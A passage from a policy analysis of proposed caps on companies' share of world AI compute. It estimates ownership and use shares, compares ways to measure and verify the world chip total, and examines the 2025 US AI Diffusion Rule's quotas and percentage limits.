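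Neither limit fixes an absolute amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a company growing at that rate cut the share of its compute used for research from 66% to 20%, its research compute would return to the original amount in about ten months. It would then stay ten months behind where it would have been without the cut. To keep research compute level for another year, the company would have to cut the share again, to 5%.

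### Who would be over the line

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million H100s and mostly in its own TPU chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had the next largest shares. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

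These figures depend on how rented compute is counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns it to the cloud company that owns the chips, not to the lab that uses them. The table also gives rough shares by use. Ownership shares are fractions of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, while use shares are fractions of the roughly 16 million that were running.

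| Company | Owned, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share owned | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | at least 12% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% | unclear |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% | unclear |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% | about 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | just over 5% | small |
| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI | very little | near zero | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | very little | near zero | 6% or more |

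The figure for Google's compute use is a minimum because about half of its compute goes to its cloud business, and some of that half runs Google's own models for business customers. Meta has no cloud business, so it uses nearly all the compute it owns.

If compute is counted by who owns it, five companies would be over a 5% cap, and only Google would be over a 20% cap. Google would still have slightly more than 20% at the low end of Epoch AI's range for its TPUs. Oracle is so close to 5% that a small error in its total or the world's could move it across the line.

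If a cap counted the compute each company uses rather than owns, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would be over 5%, and Microsoft and Amazon might be. Oracle would fall below 5% because it rents most of its AI chips to others. Probably no company would be over 20%.

An ownership test would therefore miss the two companies in Patel's forecast. If Jensen's concern is that AI companies will control most of the compute, his limit should count the compute they use. If OpenAI started with 12% of the world's running compute and grew fourfold a year while everyone else grew threefold, roughly as happened in 2025, it would reach 20% in about two years.

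#### What compliance would involve

The effects of a 5% ownership cap would depend on whether companies had to sell their excess chips, switch them off or stop buying more.

If the five largest owners had to sell about 9 million H100-equivalents, their combined share of the world's compute would fall from 71% to 25%. At least 15 other companies would have to own the remaining 75%. If there were only 15, each would own about as much compute as Oracle. MIRI's 2025 figure for 16 H100s implies a price of roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the chips sold would be worth nearly $290 billion, though newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply.

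Switching off the excess would be much more destructive, because each chip switched off would also shrink the world total. The smaller owners had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. By the formula for several companies at the cap, the total would have to fall to 5.8 million ÷ 0.75, or about 7.7 million, and each of the five could keep fewer than 400,000. Google would lose over 90% of its fleet. xAI's share would rise from 3% to about 7%, so it would have to switch off chips too.

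The mildest remedy would be to stop companies above the cap from buying more chips while letting them keep the ones they have. Google, with 5 million H100-equivalents, would meet a 20% cap once everyone else's total rose from 15 million to 20 million. If their compute grew 2.6-fold a year, this would take less than four months. For Google to meet a 5% cap, the world total would have to reach 100 million. That would take about 1.7 years if smaller owners bought all the chips that the largest companies could not, and longer if they lacked the money or electricity.

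A 20% ceiling would have briefly constrained one company, while a 5% ceiling would have forced the industry to reorganise. A 5% trigger would have required only closer supervision of the five companies above that share.

#### Owner or tenant

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, shows why it matters whether a cap counts compute by owner or by user. Epoch AI lists its owner as SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk's SpaceX formed from xAI, and its user as Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved a large block of compute from one AI developer to another without changing any ownership share.

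Ownership can be hard to establish. Some of xAI's data centres have outside co-owners, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will too, often through a joint venture or a company set up for that one project. Epoch AI assigns the chips in these data centres to companies informally, which is reasonable for research. A regulator deciding whether a company must sell billions of dollars' worth of chips would need a legal test of ownership and better evidence than the analysts' estimates, capital spending figures and chipmakers' disclosures that Epoch AI relies on.

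Compute use is no simpler to define. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, considers whether to count only the compute that labs procure and control directly. Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but does not operate the chips. Counting those chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and possibly by as much as 50%.

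A law could count each rented chip for both its owner and its user, but the shares would then add up to more than 100%. If every chip in the world were rented, they would add up to 200%, and a 5% cap would require at least 40 companies instead of 20. Two separate caps, one on ownership and one on use, would avoid this because the shares under each would add up to 100%.

### How companies would respond

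#### Standing still

Under a share cap, a company can hold back a larger rival by not buying chips, but it gives up more compute than the rival does. It must forgo four units to deny the rival one at a 20% cap, and 19 at a 5% cap. The company bears this loss alone, while all of the rival's competitors benefit. Companies that agreed to hold back together would risk prosecution under competition law.

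A percentage cap becomes riskier as the number of owners falls. In a market with only five or six large owners under a 20% cap, one company that refused to expand, perhaps only because it was short of money, could hold up all the others. Supporters can reply that the cap is meant to prevent such concentration. That is a good reason to introduce a cap early, but it does not help if the market is already concentrated.

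A company can also exceed the cap without doing anything. Under a 20% cap, if it has 20 units out of 100 and its rivals scrap 10 old ones, its share rises to 22%, and it would have to shed 2.5 units to comply. Regulators could prevent this by applying the cap only to new purchases, or by using an average of the world total over the past year. But when the total is growing 2.6-fold a year, that average would always be well below the current figure, making the cap stricter than the stated percentage.

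#### Splitting up and forming alliances

A company with 20% of the world's compute could get under a cap by splitting into four companies with 5% each. If the same people controlled all four, they would still control 20%. California's SB 53 deals with a similar problem by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and a share cap could add up their chips.

If the four companies became real competitors, supporters could count that as a success. Intermediate cases would be harder to judge, such as four independent owners each signing a long contract to supply the same AI lab, or a lab paying for a data centre that an investment fund legally owns. A test of who controls the chips would catch some of these arrangements, but regulators would have to read the contracts, and companies would write new ones with the test in mind.

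#### Renting

AI companies already rent compute, so renting is the easiest way around a cap that counts only ownership. OpenAI could double the compute it uses without owning any more of it. A cap that counts only use would let one cloud company own half of the world's AI chips, as long as it rented most of them out. That company would still have a great deal of power over its customers, since it could raise their prices or decline to renew their contracts.

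Supporters can answer with the two separate caps. Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, so they could report use as well as ownership. Reports would have to cover whole periods, because a company could otherwise rent out its excess chips during the week of the count. Chip-hour logs like those in Dean and Larsen's plan would show this. Hidden outside compute, one of the two forms of cheating that worry Dean and Larsen most, would be a problem here too.

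The cap on ownership could be higher than the cap on use, because a cloud company that serves thousands of unrelated customers may have less power over AI than a lab that uses the same number of chips for its own models.

#### Moving the advantage abroad

If only the United States adopted a cap, foreign companies could grow without limit and buy some of the chips that American companies had to sell. At the 2025 level, Chinese companies could have nearly doubled their holdings by buying only about a tenth of the 9 million H100-equivalents for sale.

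Supporters have a fairly strong reply for the near term. In 2025, Chinese companies together owned about as much AI compute as Oracle did, and their share had been falling. Probably none of them was near 5%, so even a worldwide cap would not have restrained them. The United States can also restrict who buys the chips. A cap would spread American compute among more companies without necessarily reducing it. Even a company at the 5% ceiling would have had enough chips to match the largest known training run in about a month.

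This reply is weaker for a lab that needs several million chips to compete, since it uses them for experiments and customers as well as training. It would also weaken if a foreign company began to approach the size of the American leaders. The American government could then extend the cap to foreign buyers by attaching it to sales of American-designed chips, but the cap would not cover companies that make their own chips or buy from Huawei.

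If the cap is a share of the world total, growth abroad raises the limit for American companies, though a company at a 5% cap can add only one unit of compute for every 19 that foreign companies add. Foreign growth doesn't raise the limit if the cap is a share of the American total, so an American company at its limit would have to wait for its domestic rivals to grow.

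## Measuring the world total

A regulator enforcing a global share cap needs a figure for the world's total AI compute, and no government publishes one. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which bases them mainly on chip companies' sales. Its count of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is probably right to within about 15%. A company's share can change by more than that depending on which of those chips the regulator counts and on what date.

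### From sales to a stock

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type every designer sold in each quarter.
2. Convert each type into H100-equivalents.
3. Add up all designers and quarters.
4. Subtract the chips that owners have retired.

Epoch AI does the first three and skips the fourth.

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total. It rarely reports unit sales but reports its AI computing revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. About 97% of it came from hardware and roughly 80% from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), whose chips sold for about $28,200 on average.

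- Hopper revenue: $102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.8 = $79 billion.
- Hopper chips sold: $79 billion ÷ $28,200 = 2.8 million.

The same revenue would mean 3.2 million chips at $25,000 each, or 2.5 million at $32,000. Epoch AI considers both prices plausible for 2024.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed shipment figures that provide a check on the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If each Blackwell counts as about 2.3 H100s, the model's combined total was about 7% too low.

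Google's chips are harder to count because Google designs them for itself. Broadcom, which turns the designs into finished chips, had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and about 90% of those went to Google, which puts Google's share at about $12 billion. To convert that into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

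The mix of chip models affects the estimate even more than the price does. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on its v6e chip, at about $4,100 each, it would have bought 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The same money spent on the v5p, an older chip with more memory, would have bought about 0.9 million. Epoch AI estimates the mix from product launch dates and conversations with experts.

The largest known mistake in measuring the world total involved Amazon's in-house chips. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and company statements that two Amazon campuses had about a million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025. To estimate Amazon's total, it had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2 chips those campuses held, and it first published a figure of 2.5 million. In a note in its January 2026 data, Epoch said it was "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million.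 Eight days after the date on that data, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The satellite count was a sound minimum, but the guess about chips elsewhere was too high, which added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 4%, to the world total.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which disagree widely. It estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equal to 530,000 H100s, while the US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips. The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes its unit sales, which imply it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each equal to roughly a quarter of an H100. The Chinese designs in the count make up less than 4% of the world total, so even a large error in them would hardly change that total. They will matter more if Chinese production grows quickly, and Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips.

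Several chip designers are missing from the count, including Meta and Microsoft, which make some of their own chips, and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks their chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

Leaving out retirements, by contrast, makes the total too high. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be out of use. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would have been 8% lower. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the stock.

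### The latest totals and their growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, and Epoch AI now estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Much of the difference is probably timing, since chip designers sold about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. The Stanford figure doesn't look like independent confirmation, because the report gives the same Nvidia share as Epoch AI's January data and the same growth rate, 3.3 times a year since 2022.

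AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is a better check because it starts from bottlenecks in chip production. It estimated the world's AI compute at about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected that it would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, which implies about 18 million at the end of 2025. Its definition of AI compute differs somewhat from Epoch AI's, so the close agreement between the two estimates may be partly luck.

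On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

This is growth in new sales, not in the total. A simple projection starts with the 4 million sold in the last quarter of 2025 and raises sales by 26% a quarter, or 2.5-fold a year.

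| Millions of H100-equivalents | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter | 4 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Total sold to date | 20 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 49 |

Two other figures fit this projection. Chip designers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew 2.6 times over the following year, which also gives 31 million for June 2026. It also estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, which is a fourth of the projected sales, about the same as Google's share of the existing stock.

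Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for most of its individual estimates, typically from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The ranges for Nvidia chips are narrower. For Hopper chips in the third quarter of 2024, the central estimate is 791,000 and the range is 676,000 to 930,000. Adding many estimates together cancels some errors, but not those the estimates share, such as a price that is wrong in every quarter.

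The known gaps in the estimate give a rough range for the world total. If all the chips from 2022 and 2023 had been scrapped, the total would fall from 20 million to about 18 million. If the missing designers held a full 10% of the world's compute and the model still undercounted Nvidia's newest chips, it would rise to about 23 million.

### What the unit leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures only peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and some chips compare differently with the H100 in other formats. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, counts as 0.26 of an H100 by its reported 8-bit speed but 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed. A company that owned only these chips could change its measured holdings by about a third by choosing a different format. The choice matters little for most chips, because their speed changes between formats in about the same proportion as the H100's.

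The conversion ignores memory, which is a bigger problem. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. The extra memory helps most when a chip is running a model for users, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

In a year, the world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times, while Epoch AI estimates that its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times. Suppose a company has 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, all in new chips that do twice as much agent work per unit as everyone else's. It has 20% of the world's compute by the usual measure but 33% of the capacity for running agents (40 ÷ 120). A cap meant to limit economic power might reasonably use the share of agent capacity, but regulators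 would then have to choose a test workload, and chip companies would design their chips to do well on it.

### Which chips to count

Even an accurate sales figure includes chips that are not running. New chips wait for buildings, power and cables, and Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chip, before any data centre has it. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 assumes a typical delay of one quarter. If the delay was two quarters, Epoch AI puts the figure at 12 million.

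OpenAI was using about 1.7 million chips at the time. That is 8.5% of the chips sold, 11% of 16 million or 14% of 12 million, so whether a 10% cap on use would have limited OpenAI depends on a delay that nobody has measured across the industry. Counting all chips sold avoids this problem and also prevents a company from keeping a large reserve unplugged in a warehouse, though counting running chips shows more accurately what companies can do today.

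A smuggled Nvidia chip is normally in the world total already, because somebody paid Nvidia for it, but the records have the wrong owner and country. The same is true of chips that armed forces buy from commercial designers through contractors. The total would be too low only if somebody made chips outside the visible supply chain, such as a military programme that designed and manufactured its own. Without access to TSMC's factories, such a programme would probably have to use older and slower technology.

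The world total depends on whether consumer hardware is counted. Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips, some of which can do small-scale AI work. The omission is probably modest, since close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue has come from data centres in recent years. But gaming chips' share of computing power may be larger than their share of revenue, because a gaming card can offer more arithmetic per dollar than a data-centre chip. A law that exempted everything sold as a gaming card would also give companies a reason to build clusters from such cards.

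### What errors do to a company's share

A company's share is its compute divided by the world total. Both numbers are uncertain, so its estimated share can exceed the cap when its true share doesn't, or vice versa. In the table, the true world total is 100 units unless the row gives another figure.

| Error | True share | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| A company has 20 units, and officials estimate the total at 70 | 20% | 28.6% |
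| A company has 20 units, and officials estimate the total at 130 | 20% | 15.4% |
| A company with 25 units hides 7 of them | 25% | 19.4% |
| A company has 19 units, and others hide 10 | 19% | 21.1% |
| Officials divide a company's 32 units by a total of 100 from six months ago, when the total is now 161 | 20% | 32% |

Hidden chips disappear from both halves of the fraction. If a company truly holds H units of a true total T and hides x of them, then:

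apparent share = (H − x) ÷ (T − x)

If a company with 25 units hides 7 of them, its measured share is 18 ÷ 93, just under a 20% cap. Secrecy by others raises an honest company's measured share, and can push it over the cap even if it has bought no new chips.

The first two rows assume an error of 30%, which is more than the evidence suggests for chips sold. If the world total is estimated at 20 million but could be anywhere from 18 to 23 million, a company with an apparent share of 20% has a true share of between about 17% and 22%. To be sure that a company had broken a 20% cap, a regulator would need to find an apparent share above 23%. Google, at 25%, would have been above that level at the end of 2025 if the estimate of its own holdings was right. Oracle, at just over 5%, could not have known whether it met a 5% cap.

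Using different definitions for a company's compute and the world total can distort its market share more than a bad estimate would. Microsoft owned about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 17% of all those sold by then. Dividing that figure by the 16 million that were running gives 22%, which would put Microsoft over a 20% cap.

Delay causes the same kind of mismatch. When the total grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows 61% in six months, so comparing a company's current holdings with an old total overstates its share. Using the company's holdings from the same date as the total removes most of the error, leaving only the change in its share since then. For example, a lab with 20% of the total that grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold would have 23% six months later.

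Outsiders often know less about a company's compute than about the world total. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind's compute use at the end of 2025 is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% to 16% of the compute running worldwide. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares by judgement, for example by raising Meta's. A regulator could replace these estimates with the companies' own inventories. It could also require Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to report exact unit sales, which would remove the guesses about prices and product mix for more than 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

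A law could also define the total as whatever figure the regulator last published. That figure could still be wrong, but companies would know their exact limit before buying chips, and nobody could contest a fine by disputing Huawei's output.

### What regulators could use to check

#### Supplier records and registries

Supplier records are the best evidence of how many chips exist. TSMC knows how many it made, and the designers know how many they sold and to whom. These records don't show what happened to the chips after the first sale, such as resale, smuggling or scrapping. As of late 2026, the public can see only designers' financial reports, occasional disclosures and researchers' databases. One database, which Epoch AI updated in November, uses customs and domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips went to.

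A chip registry would record each chip by serial number and require its owner to report its location, any sale and its eventual scrapping. Sastry and colleagues have proposed an international registry of this kind, but none covers the world's AI chips today. The United States had a narrower requirement to report large clusters, which ended when Biden's executive order was revoked.

A registry is most useful alongside supplier records. In the example of the company that hides 7 of its 25 units, owners have registered 93 units while suppliers have sold 100. Officials would know that 7 units were missing, though not who had them, and could start by checking the largest buyers. Chips sold before the registry opened would be harder to trace, but at present growth rates, chips more than two years old make up well under a fifth of the total.

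#### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or a different machine could answer for it.

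A location check can show that a chip is in roughly the right region, but not who owns it or who is renting it. A chip that doesn't respond may be abroad, broken or unplugged. By December 2025, Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install, but this is little use against smugglers, who would not install it.

#### Inspection and satellite images

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, read their serial numbers and find the ones that are switched off, but only if they know the data centre exists. They also need the rental contracts to learn who uses the chips.

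Epoch AI looks for data centres in news reports and satellite images, then uses the images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, chips and cost. In September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. This is impressive for a small research group without legal powers, but it leaves out more than half of the compute. A huge new campus is also easier to identify in satellite images than a few rows of servers in an old building.

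China's compute is particularly hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their largest machines, though it did not find that this had reduced its coverage.

#### Energy data

Electricity use is hard to hide and limits how many chips a site can run, but estimating compute from it requires knowing which chips are there. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and about half of that powers the chips, then by the power ratings in Epoch AI's data it could be running 125,000 of Nvidia's old A100s, equivalent to 39,000 H100s, or 132,000 of Google's v6e chips, equivalent to 122,000 H100s.

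Officials would also have to distinguish power capacity from power consumption. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts and reports that such sites typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 99 sites could run about 18 million H100-equivalents, but an estimate based only on their average consumption would be between 11 and 15 million.

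Energy data are therefore useful for catching a company that reports far too few chips, but unreliable for deciding whether it has 19% or 21% of the world total. They also do not account for chips in storage.

### Checking a single training run

A regulator can enforce a fixed threshold on training compute without these worldwide figures. If a developer reports that a model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, the regulator can recalculate the total with the six-operations rule and compare it with the chip-hours on the developer's cloud bills. If the bills are for 20,000 H100s over 100 days, the total at 40% utilisation is 6.9 × 10^25, which fits the report. If they are for 40,000, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, and the developer has to explain why it did not report crossing the American threshold.

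This check involves one developer and perhaps one or two cloud companies, usually all under the jurisdiction of the same court. The developer could still evade it by splitting the run among several clouds or describing part of it as an unrelated experiment, and the disputes over synthetic data and distillation remain. But the result does not depend on estimates of Huawei's sales or the age of chips in Texas.

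The advantage is much smaller for a fixed ceiling that bans large runs everywhere, because officials must be confident that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model, and a secret run can be small. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. It would contain 0.005% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and use little more than a megawatt.

Cheating on a share cap takes far more hardware than cheating on a fixed FLOP threshold. At the end of 2025, 7% of the world total was 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Running them would have taken about 1.6 gigawatts, most of the power capacity of all OpenAI's data centres. A company could leave some of the hardware idle or spread it among many tenants and shell companies, but suppliers would still have records of the sales.

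## The 2025 US chip export rule that used both

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This chip export rule gave most countries a fixed quota of AI chips and set limits for large data-centre companies as percentages of their own compute. It is the closest thing to a trial of both designs in AI law, but the Trump administration abandoned it two days before anyone had to comply.

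The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. Buyers from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally get chips without a licence. China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others remained under the existing near-ban. All other countries, including India and Iceland, formed a middle group subject to the quotas.

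### Fixed quotas for countries and operators

The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. Biden's 2023 threshold for computing clusters did not adjust for bit length.

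Each middle-group country could acquire chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and the end of 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, and the law firm Perkins Coie gives roughly the same figure. The quota didn't depend on a country's size, so India's was the same as Iceland's. BIS would normally approve licences up to the quota and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to double the quota.

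The quota limited the stock of chips in a country, excluding those exported before 2025. A chip stopped counting once it failed or its owner lost or resold it. If an owner sold a chip to smugglers and reported it lost, the country could import another.

Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the quota, so thirty such buyers could have added about 50,000 H100s a year beyond it. A parent company and its subsidiaries counted as one buyer, which would have made it harder to split up orders.

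A data-centre owner that passed a security review could become a "national validated end user" and get a separate, much larger quota in each country where BIS approved it. This quota rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 270,000 at the end of 2026. It was 320,000 throughout 2027, a figure also given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. These chips did not count towards the country's quota, and one country could have several approved owners.

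BIS set the operator quotas about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, and it wrote that forecast into the rule as fixed numbers. The quota for the end of 2026 implies that BIS expected a frontier cluster of about 270,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That was a reasonable guess, since the Colossus 1 data centre holds roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The flat quota for 2027 looks much less reasonable, because it would have stayed a year behind the frontier only if the largest clusters had barely grown during 2026. The world's stock of AI compute probably more than doubled that year.

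### How the country quota would have aged

If a country used its whole quota on H100s and put them all in one cluster, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. That would have been a record-breaking training run in January 2025. The same cluster would need about 19 months to match today's largest known run, which used roughly 10^27 operations.

The quota would also have shrunk as a share of the world's compute. In March 2025, 50,000 H100s were about 0.5% of the total. If the total has reached the 49 million projected for December 2026, they are now about 0.1%.

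If training methods had become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, then by early 2028 the cluster could have trained a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and done so in about two days. The quota would therefore have become less effective at keeping the country from any particular dangerous ability, even as it held the country further behind the frontier.

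Buying newer chips would not have given a country more total computing power under the quota, because a faster chip has a higher TPP and uses more of the quota. A B300's TPP is 36,000 based on its 16-bit speed, so the country could have had about 22,000 of them. The limit would have been lower if the B300 scored higher in another number format, because the rule used a chip's highest score. At the 21% utilisation of the Beam run, 22,000 B300s would do about half as much useful training work as 50,000 H100s at 40%. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP ignores memory, so a country could have bought H200s, which have more memory, instead of H100s without using more of its quota.

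### The 10^26 line for model weights

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The controls covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the figure from Biden's 2023 order. Sending these weights abroad required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse if the recipient was based outside the trusted countries. Recipients in trusted countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely.

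The rule exempted models with published weights. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the moment. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download.

This second exemption meant that the threshold would rise as open models improved. Suppose matching the best open model with the most efficient published methods took 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 would still need a licence.

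BIS specified that the threshold should not fall when algorithms improved, so that exporters could be certain of it. But if methods became three times as efficient, matching the same open model would take only 10^26 operations, while the threshold stayed at 3 × 10^26. A developer could then use the better methods to train a closed model far more capable than any open one, stay just under the threshold, and export the model freely.

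The rule treated synthetic data much more strictly than the state laws did. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it. The student model in the earlier distillation example would have a total of about 5.1 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold, because the count would include the operations used to train its teacher and generate the teacher's outputs.

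### Percentages of a company's own compute

Companies based in the trusted countries could apply to become "universal validated end users". One approval would let them build data centres almost anywhere except China and the other restricted countries, within three limits:

- No more than 25% of the company's AI compute could be outside the trusted countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
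- An American company could have no more than 50% outside the United States.

Each percentage was a share of the total TPP of the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The company could work out its limits from its own inventory, without an estimate of the world total, and it would report its chips to BIS twice a year. A company could have overstated its chips at home to make its foreign share look smaller, but BIS could have compared the company's reports with suppliers' sales records.

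The table shows how the limits would have applied to an imaginary American company that had 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 and grew its fleet 2.6-fold a year. The last two rows give the fixed quotas for comparison.

| H100-equivalents | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole fleet | 2 million | 5.2 million | 13.5 million |
| Most outside the United States (50%) | 1 million | 2.6 million | 6.8 million |
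| Most outside the trusted countries (25%) | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Most in one middle-group country (7%) | 140,000 | 364,000 | 946,000 |
| Quota for a national operator in one country | 40,000 | 120,000 | 320,000 |
| Ordinary quota for a whole country | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

In early 2025 this one company could have placed nearly three times as much compute in a middle-group country as all the ordinary licensed buyers there combined, and two years later about 19 times as much. The company's limits were set as percentages, so they would have grown with the industry, while the country quota would have stayed fixed unless officials revised it.

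A company at the 25% limit would have had to add three chips in the trusted countries for every one it added elsewhere. At the 7% limit for a single middle-group country, it would have needed to add about 13 chips in other countries for each one it added there. A company could have raised its own limit under the Diffusion Rule by installing more chips at home, whereas a company at a cap on world share has to wait for others to buy chips. It could also have raised its limit through a merger. If the imaginary company had bought a rival with a million chips, all in the United States, it could have put another 70,000 in each middle-group country.

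The percentages applied to the owner of the chips, so they did not bind an AI lab that rented all its compute. BIS dealt with renting partly through the weight threshold. Without permission, an approved operator could not train a model above that threshold outside the trusted countries, or train one anywhere for a customer based outside them. It could still rent out chips for running finished models.

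### The objections

The chip industry saw the rule as too restrictive and bad for American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The Trump administration agreed and said the rule would also harm diplomatic relations. BIS called its own rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

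Critics were right that the rule was complex. A data-centre company might have had to know its country's quota, its own quota for the quarter, its parent company's nationality and the training history of its customers' models. But much of this complexity came from ranking countries and buyers, and would have remained if BIS had used only quotas or only percentages.

CSIS argued that the rule could defeat its own purpose by giving countries in the middle group a reason to turn to open-source AI. China is the most prolific contributor to open-source AI, so these countries might end up building on Chinese technology instead of American. CSIS also disputed the claim that the limits would affect only a handful of countries, citing India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and especially Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

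The percentage limits weaken the claim that Malaysia would have run short of compute. The five largest American owners held about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If BIS had approved all five, they could together have placed about a million in Malaysia, twenty times the country's ordinary quota. Malaysian companies would have been allowed far fewer chips unless BIS approved them as national operators, so a government that wanted compute under local control would still have had a reason to look to China.

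### Rescission and what followed

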